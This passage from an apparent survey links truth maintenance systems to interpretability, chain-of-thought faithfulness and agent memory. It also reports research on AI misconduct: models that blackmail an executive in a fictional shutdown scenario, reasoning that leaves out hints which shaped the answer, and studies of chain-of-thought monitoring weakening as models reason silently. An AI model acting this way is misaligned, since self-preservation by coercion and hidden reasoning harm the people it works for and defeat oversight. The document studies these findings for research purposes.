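A network may also have a second way to reach the same answer. When Wang's group disabled the name movers in GPT-2 Small, other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer in a larger model recalling facts, another layer increased its effect and partly compensated.

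This resembles alternative support. Researchers who remove one route at a time may conclude that neither matters. Doyle found the same flaw in recovering reasons from a ranking. A truth maintenance system records the second justification before the first one fails, whereas researchers studying a network may see the second route only after they have disabled the first.

Finding such backup routes takes many more tests. A network with 1,000 components needs 1,000 interventions to test each one alone, but 499,500 to test every pair and more than 166 million to test every group of three. A 2026 method by Gong and colleagues needs fewer tests. It disables the main circuit, which researchers must already know, and finds its backups by looking for components that have become more important.

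Some apparent backups may not be second reasons. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed compensation in models of many sizes and families, but it was imperfect and varied from one text to another. They attributed part of it to a step that rescales the activations to a standard size and so enlarges the remaining contributions when one disappears.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation, that some components constantly counteract others. If one head adds 5 to the score for "Mary", and a second head always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, the score is 5 − 2 = 3. Disabling the first head removes both the 5 and the subtraction of 2, so the score falls by only 3, to 0. The difference can look like new support from another component, although none has appeared. On Wang's task, all seven of the heads whose behaviour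 followed the paper's rule counteracted other components in this way.

The distinction matters for retraction because a real second route can preserve an answer after someone removes the first, but a counterweight can't. In the Dallas example, the direct route to Austin could preserve the answer even if an editor cut the connection between Dallas and Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they examined.

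### From one prompt to many

A justification for "the marquee arrives by noon" applies whenever the program considers the marquee. To get something similar from a network, researchers would have to combine graphs from many prompts, and the features often don't match. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a related finding that one widely used method produces markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

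Researchers can also ignore prompts and calculate how strongly each feature could affect every other one through the replacement model's fixed weights. This gives large weights to many pairs of features that are never active together, so those connections never affect an answer. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by restricting the calculation to addition. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route works out that the answer ends in 5 and another estimates its size. In the fixed weights, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for a number ending in 5. These connections look like general justifications, and they include alternative justifications for the same conclusion. But the researchers could check every pair of numbers up to 99, and few other subjects can be checked so completely.

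Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the graphs quicker to produce and interpret. Labelling and grouping the features in one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a program that writes four or five variations of the original prompt, with different names in the same sentence, and interprets each feature by how it responds to them. Patel and colleagues had a language model group features from short descriptions, for about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. They processed 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia this way and had another model select ten graphs for review. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model had written anything about water, apparently because the model was going to name the North Fork of a river. The method did less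 well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse.

Arora and colleagues grouped neurons across many prompts by which input words activated them and which output words they made more likely. One language model then described each group, and another predicted the group's behaviour from the description. On the capitals task, predictions of what activated a group had an average correlation of 0.77 with the group's actual behaviour using these descriptions, and 0.78 using descriptions written by people. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.81 against 0.65.

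Circuit searches have also become more general. *MechRL* (2026) trained a program on twelve behaviours to remove unneeded connections, and the program then found circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search. Most of these tests use tasks researchers already understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that researchers chose such tasks for their simplicity, and that attempts on arbitrary behaviour have gone less well.

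### Using the shape of a graph

A graph may be useful even if nobody can read a justification from it. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Such a model may give a wrong answer even when the documents contain the right one. For each of three question sets, they traced 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The graphs of correct answers had longer chains and more connections, and influence was spread over more of the text, whereas in the graphs of incorrect answers it tended to be concentrated in a few places.

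Guo and colleagues used these differences to detect errors, and reduced errors by strengthening the question's influence on the model's answer. Their detector estimates whether an answer is wrong, but a model can also guess correctly without support. The detector also can't identify which passage should have supported the answer, so it could warn a user about a conclusion but not carry out a retraction. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares traced graphs with the reasoning that a model writes out. It traces only selected words in each sentence, because tracing a long text in full takes too much computation.

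### Limits on any method

Better tools may overcome many of these problems, but some questions about networks are hard for every method. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied networks made only of MLP layers. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. A sufficient circuit is the nearest equivalent to an environment in de Kleer's system. Finding one below a given size is NP-hard, even for a single input. Many related problems remain hard for shallow networks or when an approximate answer is enough.

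They also identified an easier task, which is to find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it needs. Since the whole network is sufficient and the empty set normally isn't, adding neurons in a fixed order must at some point turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one. By repeatedly halving the range, a program can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The neuron added at that point is necessary to the resulting circuit, but an unknown number of the others may not be. A justification with unnecessary premises would make a program withdraw conclusions too often.

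Checking a claim about every possible input is harder still. Someone might want to know whether any text could lead a model to accept that the coast road is closed and still expect the van to use it. The basic form of this question is whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that any algorithm for it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether two transformers always give the same answer is equally hard.

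The proof relies on how much a small transformer can express. Bergsträßer and colleagues show how to build transformers that count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ but grow only moderately in size with N. The shortest input that such a transformer accepts can be about as long as the number it counts to. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits.

These are worst cases, and the theorem concerns simplified transformers in which each attention head copies from exactly one position. It also allows inputs of any length, while real models accept only a limited amount of text. It may therefore still be possible to check a particular model for a particular dependency, though the theorem rules out a fast method that works for every transformer. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as a reason to check a model's statements against a separate record of the conversation instead of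 tracing dependencies inside the network.

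## Written reasoning as a record of dependencies, 2022–2026

A language model can write a list of statements, which tracing a network's activations rarely produces. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more multi-step problems when a prompt led them to write out intermediate steps, now known as a chain of thought, before answering. Since 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write long chains of thought, often thousands of words, before answering.

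A chain of thought looks like the record in a truth maintenance system. Its statements come in a fixed order, and words such as "so" and "therefore" seem to link each one to earlier ones. The model writes each step from the question and the text so far, so no step can depend on a later one, which rules out circular support. If the links were accurate, a program could store each sentence as a node and each "therefore" as a justification, without looking inside the network.

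Two graphs can connect the same sentences. The logical graph shows which earlier steps are enough to derive a step, and the causal graph shows which earlier steps changed what the model wrote. In EL these were the same, because the facts that implied a conclusion were also the ones that produced it. But a language model can write a conclusion that follows from its earlier steps even when something other than those steps led it to that conclusion.

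### The logical graph and the causal graph

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, define the logical graph exactly. For each step, they choose a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

1. The question and the steps in the set together are enough to derive the new step directly.
2. No smaller part of the set would be enough.

An arrow then runs from the whole set to the new step. A graph whose arrows can start from several points at once is called a hypergraph, and each arrow here works like one of Doyle's justifications with an empty outlist. But the definition keeps only one set for each step. In the A-to-G graph, E followed from A and B together or from C alone, and this hypergraph would record only one of those reasons. A program that used it to retract conclusions could withdraw one that still had another reason to support it.

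To see how the causal graph can differ, suppose someone asks a model: "The fair organiser needs the van by noon. It leaves at nine and drives 120 km at a steady 40 km per hour. Putting up the marquee takes an hour. When will the marquee be up?" The model writes four steps. The last column shows the results of an imaginary test in which someone removes earlier steps and has the model continue.

| Step | Text | Logical support | Earlier steps that affect the wording |
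|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drive takes 120 ÷ 40 = 3 hours. | the question alone | none |
| 2 | The organiser needs the van by noon. | the question alone | none |
| 3 | The van arrives at noon. | step 1 | mostly step 2 |
| 4 | The marquee will be up at one. | step 3 | step 3 |

Every step is correct, and step 3 follows from step 1. But the model wrote "noon" mainly because the word had just appeared in step 2. Now suppose the van can only go 30 km per hour, so the drive takes four hours. In the logical graph, steps 3 and 4 lose their support and should be retracted. The causal graph shows that the model may still write "noon" if someone runs it again with the new speed.

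Liu and colleagues measure this gap by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a step when given the question and all the earlier steps, the question and only the step's logical support, or the question alone. To compare two sets of probabilities, P and Q, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums P × ln(P/Q) over the possible words and is zero when P and Q are the same.

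Suppose that in step 3 the model gives "noon" a probability of 0.9 with steps 1 and 2 present, 0.6 with step 1 alone, and 0.5 with neither, and that the only other possible word is "one". The effect of text outside the logical support is

D₁ = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226,

and the effect of the logical support is

D₂ = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020.

The unfaithfulness of the step is D₁/(D₁ + D₂), which here is about 92%. The measure counts any effect from outside the chosen set as unfaithful. If a step had two good derivations and the model relied on the one the graph left out, the score would rise even though the model had reasoned properly.

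### Hints that the text leaves out

The earliest well-known tests changed the prompt or the written reasoning and checked the effect on the answer, without building graphs. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models tended to choose "(A)" for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Accuracy on 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If it stays the same, the model didn't need the original text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites Lanham's study as evidence that larger models may rely less on their written reasoning than smaller ones.

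Reasoning models can also omit influences on their answers from their written reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave two of these models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

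An unmentioned hint is a missing premise, like the road report that the problem solver left out of its justification for the noon arrival. If someone later withdraws the hint, the text doesn't show which conclusions to reconsider. But the omission doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in a reply that a hint can act through the steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

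### Rewriting the text from one sentence onward

Cutting the text short can also hide the contribution of early steps. If a model always works out a crucial number near the end, it gets the answer wrong when a researcher demands one sooner. None of the earlier steps then seems to help, even if one of them led the model to that calculation.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to measure how a sentence in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They removed the sentence, had the model continue from that point 100 times, and kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. They tested 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for ten difficult maths problems.

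In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 110 in binary and the first digit therefore needs only three. The model's chance of answering correctly rose sharply after its thirteenth sentence, in which it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The researchers missed this sentence's importance when they made the model answer immediately instead of continuing to reason.

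Across the 20 solutions, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work affected the answer more than calculations and recalled facts did. Ranking the sentences by their role in a strict logical graph would give nearly the opposite order. The graph needs no arrow from "I'll convert it to decimal", because that sentence is not a premise of any calculation. The calculations that support the answer are often ones the model would have written anyway once it had the plan.

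Deleting a sentence may also fail to remove its content. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that models often wrote the same idea again a few sentences later. Similarly, if someone marks a node out in a truth maintenance system but leaves its justification valid, the next update brings the node back in. The researchers therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text before measuring its effect.

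Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a fictional scenario in which a company's AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and blackmails the executive responsible. They took 20 responses containing blackmail from each of four models. Some included sentences about self-preservation that seem to explain the blackmail. These sentences usually disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, 0.002 is roughly the difference between 50% and 53%. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues don't treat these results as proof that self-preservation played no part, since a model might represent it internally without the sentences.

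They also found that earlier experiments with edited text may have understated how much models depend on their written reasoning. When they inserted handwritten sentences against blackmail, the models often ignored them, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

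Macar and colleagues studied unmentioned hints by giving a model multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where (B) was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they chose one response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentence of that response into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

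The more sentences Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The written steps therefore carried the hint's influence, but it was spread across sentences. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. Retraction is difficult here because withdrawing the hint should weaken many steps slightly, while a justification is either valid or not.

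### Measuring every pair of steps

Resampling takes a lot of computation, so other researchers keep the text fixed and measure how its parts affect one another. Wei and colleagues remove one unit, such as a sentence, at a time from the question or the reasoning and record how much the probability of each later unit falls. Their method, AttriCoT, then models each later unit's score as a sum of fixed contributions from the earlier units that are present. The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units.

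To compare the methods, they used each one to rank the earlier units by importance, removed the highest-ranked units, and measured how far the probability of the later unit fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. The table gives the results on school maths problems. "Thought Anchors" here means a second method from that study, which hides one sentence from the model's attention. The last column uses the better of two prompts.

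| Model that wrote the reasoning | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors | The model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 231.0 | 195.6 | 107.3 |
| Qwen 14B, trained the same way | 216.7 | 181.8 | 117.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained the same way | 138.6 | 123.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, standard version | 166.6 | 161.3 | 67.5 |

AttriCoT has an advantage in this test because both use the same kind of measurement, but that advantage can't easily explain why the models ranked their own dependencies so badly. A model with 120 billion parameters ranked them somewhat better from the text, but still scored well below AttriCoT. None of these models could reliably report the reasons for a step, which a problem solver has to do.

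A sum also can't distinguish joint premises from alternatives. Removing one sentence at a time can miss alternative support, as can removing one component at a time inside a network. Wei and colleagues tried removing pairs of sentences too, which helped slightly, but they still fitted a sum. They suggest that formulas with "and" and "or" could replace the sum. Bogdan and colleagues also say that their methods don't fully handle steps with several sufficient causes.

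The methods don't always produce the same causal graph either. When Bogdan and colleagues compared the effects of hiding a sentence with those of resampling it, the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Some difference is expected, because hiding a sentence measures its direct effect on another one, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences between them.

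Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace those indirect effects back to the prompt. Their graphs connect pieces of text, unlike the attribution graphs that connect features inside a network. For each generated sentence, the weights of the incoming arrows add up to 1. Suppose that step 1 takes 0.7 of its weight from prompt sentence P and 0.3 from prompt sentence Q, and that step 2 takes 0.2 from P and 0.8 from step 1. The total influence of P on step 2 is

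0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76,

and that of Q is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A method that counted only direct effects would miss Q entirely. Including the indirect effects improved the accuracy of several attribution methods, by up to 40% on average.

This arithmetic assumes that all of a step's support comes from the text. If the model recalls from its parameters that Paris is the capital of France, the weights still have to add up to 1, so the graph attributes the fact to whatever sentences came before it. Walker and Ewetz also set negative influences to zero to keep the totals stable, which removes cases where one sentence makes another less likely. Bogdan and colleagues found such cases, including a solution in which writing down a total made the model 22 percentage points less likely to write a later sentence that began a check. Doyle's system could have recorded such a dependence in an outlist.

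### How far the two graphs agree

Liu and colleagues compared the two graphs directly, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two sets of maths problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts. A stronger language model worked out the logical support for each step. Without hints, 18%, 20% and 26% of the measured dependence on earlier steps was on steps outside that support.

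They then gave the model its earlier answer, said that an expert agreed with it, and told the model not to mention this. Unfaithfulness in the final answer rose on all three sets, from 3.1% to 5.0%, 2.9% to 6.2% and 5.5% to 7.7%. When they instead supplied an outline of the intermediate steps, unfaithfulness rose across the whole text, most clearly on the questions that combine facts, where it went from 26% to 33%.

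The model could have received these low scores without needing most of its written reasoning. The question stays in place in every comparison, so a step that the model could have written from the question alone adds little to either D₁ or D₂. A model could solve a whole problem internally, write out a derivation, and still receive a low score.

The logical graph was much easier to obtain. Liu and colleagues had three models from different companies extract it from the same answers, and the arrows matched closely, with agreement scores between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1. The models might make the same mistakes, but the result suggests a capable model can read logical dependencies from clearly written steps. The logical graph is enough for a program that only has to keep written conclusions consistent. Predicting what the model will do after a premise changes requires the causal graph, which still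 takes a lot of work to measure and is incomplete.

### Solving problems without writing the steps

By the end of 2026, models could solve much harder problems without writing any steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, had them answer maths problems without writing out their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested earlier got beyond problems that take about six minutes.

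AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links the change to better pre-training. Models with lower perplexity, which predict the next piece of text better, also reason better without written steps. Some changes to a network's design help too. The study concludes that chains of thought will become less useful for oversight as models improve, although it calls its measures imperfect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects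 further evidence for the link and calls on every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models.

Theory also suggests that some written steps will remain necessary. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) points out that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. A search may need any number of steps, and the program must decide along the way which step to take next and when to stop. A model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back can continue for as long as the problem requires.

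For example, a model might have to track a ball hidden under one of five cups while someone swaps pairs of cups thousands of times. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, it needs only the latest position and the next swap to continue. If a researcher changes "cup 3" to "cup 4" halfway through, the later positions should change accordingly. The logical and causal graphs agree in this case, so the text works much like a dependency record. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Von Arx and Deng that found chains of thought may become more faithful as tasks get harder.

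The argument from fixed depth applies to problems of unlimited length, and it doesn't show where the limit is for a particular model. It also requires only that the model store intermediate results in the text, not that the words mean what a reader would take them to mean. As models improve, they can do more before needing to write anything down. One model may have needed written steps to solve a six-minute problem, while a later model can write the same steps after it has in effect found the answer. A reader couldn't tell the two cases apart from the text alone.

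## Justification records in the memory of language-model agents, 2025–2026

A model normally uses a chain of thought only until it has answered, but an agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as web searches and code, may rely on its conclusions for months. It stores them as text outside the model, and the surrounding software adds the relevant ones to later prompts. This saves the agent from repeating its work, but a conclusion can remain in storage after the facts that justified it have changed. Correcting it doesn't require changing the model's parameters, which avoids the problems of knowledge editing, but someone still has to identify which conclusions need correcting. In 2026, several research groups returned to truth maintenance to address this problem.

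### True records and stale conclusions

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated chats with an agent that publishes software. In the first session, the user pastes a list showing that a library, grouse v2, uses a certain model, which depends on a signing key, onyx v4. The agent checks all three, and its memory records that grouse v2 passed. In session 23, the user mentions a security notice revoking onyx v4. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The agent's software retrieves the record that grouse v2 passed, and the agent publishes the library. The record was true when the agent wrote it, and neither the record nor the request mentions the key.

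In these chats, an agent that stored separate facts in memory published 62% of the objects whose failure was further up such a chain. Showing the model its entire memory at once reduced this to 25%. Even retrieving the right update may not be enough. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the memory system LightMem failed to adapt in 78.6% of the cases where it had already retrieved the new evidence.

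Wang's group built Tether, a program that adds a field to each stored verdict listing the exact versions the verdict depends on. The model fills in this field when it records the verdict, while the links are still in its prompt. Before the agent reads a verdict, ordinary code follows the links through the entire memory. If anything the verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the code marks the verdict as unsettled, not false. Tether recomputes this status at every reading, like the lazy truth maintenance design that stores no statuses.

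With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the objects that had a failure further up the chain, and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was just as safe, but required 32% more checks than Tether.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Doyle's work as a foundation for revising memory and shows the benefit of selective repair with a small calculation. An agent's plan covers two projects and a joint release, and a notice then invalidates the audit of one project. If getting everything wrong is a loss of 1, leaving the plan alone gives an average loss of 1/4. Clearing the entries for both projects gives a loss of 1/8, because the agent repeats finished work half the time. Withdrawing only the audit gives a loss of 0.

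### Models report links and code follows them

In most of these systems, a language model takes the place of the problem solver and reports statements and links, while ordinary code stores the links and follows them when something changes.

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a looser version to diagnose failures in computer services. The model examines one service at a time and labels it as the source of the failure, a symptom, or healthy. Ordinary code stores the labels and, when one changes, has the model reconsider the neighbouring services. If a label keeps changing, the code marks it undecided, which prevents the endless updating that could occur in Doyle's procedure. This design did seven times better on average than a standard agent on a score that rewards getting the diagnosis right in most runs.

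The TRACE system relies more on the model. When an agent returns to a task that others have changed, a model searches for changes that undermine the agent's old memories without mentioning them. On one set of such cases, TRACE was 59% accurate, compared with 33% for the best of three simpler methods. But TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per case, and this kind of search can miss dependencies.

### The graph walk in Grounded Continuation

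He and colleagues built a program that checks whether a model's next statement in a conversation still has support in what people have said so far. The work is divided in the usual way. A language model translates each remark into one or more of eight operations, such as observe, hypothesize, support, undermine and revise, and code then updates a dependency map. Each claim has an entry in the map, which records its status (active, weakened, abandoned or resolved) and the other entries it depends on.

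Suppose the fair organiser discusses her plans with such a program. The program enters the driver's message and the road report in the map as observations, and the noon arrival as a hypothesis that rests on both. When she explains that the highways office meant a different road, the program marks the road report as abandoned. If the model then writes that the caterer can set up at one, the program follows the links from the caterer to the noon arrival and then to the road report. Because the road report is marked as abandoned, the program flags the statement as ungrounded.

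To find everything a retraction affects, the program follows the links in reverse, from the withdrawn premise to its dependents. He and his colleagues prove that this search finds exactly the entries with a recorded path to the premise, even if some links form loops. The search time grows at most linearly with the size of the map and was under half a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

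This guarantee is weaker than that of a justification-based system, because each entry has only one list of supports and every item on it must hold. The volunteers should come for two separate reasons, the marquee and the chairs. With both reasons on one list, the program would flag this conclusion as soon as the marquee became doubtful, even if the other reason still held. In the A-to-G graph, retracting A would flag E, F and G, the same result as the first pass of two-pass retraction. The "support" operation adds new evidence to the same list, so each addition is one more item that can fail. A programmer could enter a claim twice, with separate reasons, but any later conclusion would still have to depend on particular copies.

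He and colleagues tested the map on two sets of questions about changing information. In ReviseQA, a model must re-evaluate a conclusion after each of seven changes to a text. In the other set, the model receives a long stream of facts, 35–40% of which are later replaced, and must give the current values. The table compares the map with ordinary retrieval, which looks up passages related to the question.

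| What the model had to get right | Qwen2.5 7B, retrieval | Qwen2.5 7B, map | GPT-4o, retrieval | GPT-4o, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first two changes in ReviseQA | 35.6% | 54.4% | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| All seven changes in ReviseQA | 14.9% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| The current value of one fact | 46.3% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| A chain of several current facts | 4.0% | 64.2% | 13.0% | 73.8% |

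In these runs, the test sets supplied every update in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted the updates from raw text instead, accuracy on ReviseQA changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. For the streams of facts, the extracted map matched the supplied one completely at 6,000 tokens and overlapped with it by 98.9% at 32,000.

Extraction was probably this accurate because both sets consist of plain statements and explicit changes. He and colleagues wrote a 13-turn conversation between engineers tracing a fault, and GPT-4o identified exactly the right operations on 52% of its turns at best, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 63%. On longer everyday conversations, the map raised the average score for questions about revised information from 0.202 to 0.249, but made no significant difference for questions about unchanged information.

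Following correct links was much easier than extracting them. In 64 cases where the correct links were supplied, the graph search found every affected step and no others. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given the full record of about 51,000 tokens.

### Three sources of links

*Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) adapts Doyle's design most directly. Its system stores facts from an organisation's documents and interpretations of those facts. For example, it may infer from four facts about a foundation, a consortium and some county governments that working with the consortium is the best way into the foundation's climate programme. When the system infers an interpretation, it records the supporting facts as a justification, and an interpretation can have several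 alternative justifications.

The design leaves out Doyle's outlists, so a claim that depends on there being no competing bid needs a stored fact that none exists. It also rejects any justification that would create a circle. The code can therefore update the affected interpretations in a single pass, updating each one after those it depends on. An interpretation that loses its support and later regains it comes back only as a proposal, which a person has to accept.

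When a language model judges that a new fact supports an existing interpretation, the code adds that fact as a sufficient reason on its own, so one wrong judgement could keep the interpretation in place after its real reasons are gone. The published tests measured search rather than retraction, so they don't show how often this happens. In those tests, the full system scored 0.081 higher than a search of the facts alone on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1.

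Yiqi Wang, who led the work on Tether, also led two projects that got their links in other ways. People supplied the links in one of them (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in *PACMI*). Each of the 100 test cases has six memories, three of which form a chain, and new evidence that replaces the first memory in the chain. The code marks the replaced memory as superseded, the next one as needing verification and the last as useful only for questions about the past.

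PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Spreading the change along the chain contributed little. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). The model was given up to five of only six memory entries at a time, so these usually included the new evidence anyway. Checking questions for outdated assumptions mattered more. Without this check, accuracy fell to 83%. Keeping old memories also helped. PACMI answered every question about the past correctly, while a rival method that rewrote old memories answered only 42% correctly.

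The other project, StateGraph, recovers links that conversations don't state. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose free Friday afternoon makes a review at three possible. The user later mentions a flight that afternoon but not the review. StateGraph proposes links from clues such as a shared task or the word "because". It then asks the model whether the dependent statement would still hold if the earlier one failed and all other evidence stayed the same. If the answer is no, the link is strict. When a strict premise fails, StateGraph looks for other support before withdrawing the conclusion.

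On 50 cases, the recovered links scored 61.7% on F1, which penalises both missed and false links. StateGraph scored 79.5% for identifying the conclusions to withdraw, against 64.3% for the best existing system. The withdrawal score can be higher than the link score because some link errors don't change any conclusion's status. Without the check for other support, the rate of wrong withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21.0%.

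The evidence for StateGraph is thin. The group wrote the cases itself and didn't record how many times it ran each test, and only ten of the cases have chains of three or more steps. The same model also proposes the links, tests them and looks for alternatives, so it may repeat its mistakes at each stage.

### What missing links do

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for research agents that links experiments, evidence, claims and manuscript sentences, and measures the effect of imperfect links. On computer-generated graphs with every link correct, the ledger identified exactly the right claims to withdraw in all 815 tests. With 5% of the links deleted at random, 17.2% of the manuscript statements that should have been removed remained.

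Errors add up along a chain. If a statement depends on a withdrawn result through four links, and each link has a 5% chance of being missing, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

False links also caused errors, because a false reason can keep an invalid claim in. With 10% false links and none missing, 23.4% of the invalid statements stayed in. The figure was 57.1% when the ledger treated every set of joint premises as separate reasons, each sufficient alone. These percentages depend on the artificial graphs, but they show that a record with nearly every link can still leave many invalid statements in.

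Dependencies on the absence of a belief are especially easy to leave out. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has stored a person's important contacts as Ana, Ben and Chloé. The person counts anyone with enough recent one-off meetings as important, so a model that cites its evidence will list the meetings with these three people. If Dan later has enough meetings to qualify, none of the cited records changes, and a program that watches only those records won't reconsider the list. In Doyle's terms, the list depends on "Dan is an important contact" being out, but the citations contain no outlist. Xu and colleagues found that records built from a model's citations missed later additions of this kind.

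They also tested what happens after a program detects a change. When the person redefined "important", a memory that detected nearly every change and had the model re-derive the value was right for 6.7% of the affected items, compared with 7.5% for a memory that never detected the change. The four smaller models re-derived at most a quarter of these values correctly, while ordinary code applying the definition got at least 91% right. Having the models write programs to compute the values closed most of the gap, and a stronger Claude model came close to exact results when it was given all the relevant records. A truth maintenance system leaves re-derivation to the problem solver, so even a perfect dependency record wouldn't have helped here.

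### Receipts for a graph of cancer research

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested whether a model can report the reasons for its own conclusions. The model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, read 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that had since been retracted. A program then built a graph with four kinds of item:

- 2,784 claims taken directly from the abstracts;
- 165 merges, which treat different names as referring to the same thing;
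- 21,373 further links, which ordinary code derived from the claims and merges using published rules;
- 59 summaries of groups of related items.

Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers works in a rule-based program, but a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so its output differs between runs. When Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items and shared no summaries. Nearly nine-tenths of the differences were links derived by rule, because changing one claim can alter many such links.

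Leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248 items, so comparing two fresh builds would obscure the effect of the retractions. The build without these papers probably reused stored answers for the other abstracts, because otherwise it would have differed at least as much as the second full build did. Choudhary acknowledges that rebuilding would be more informative in a program that stores and reuses its decisions.

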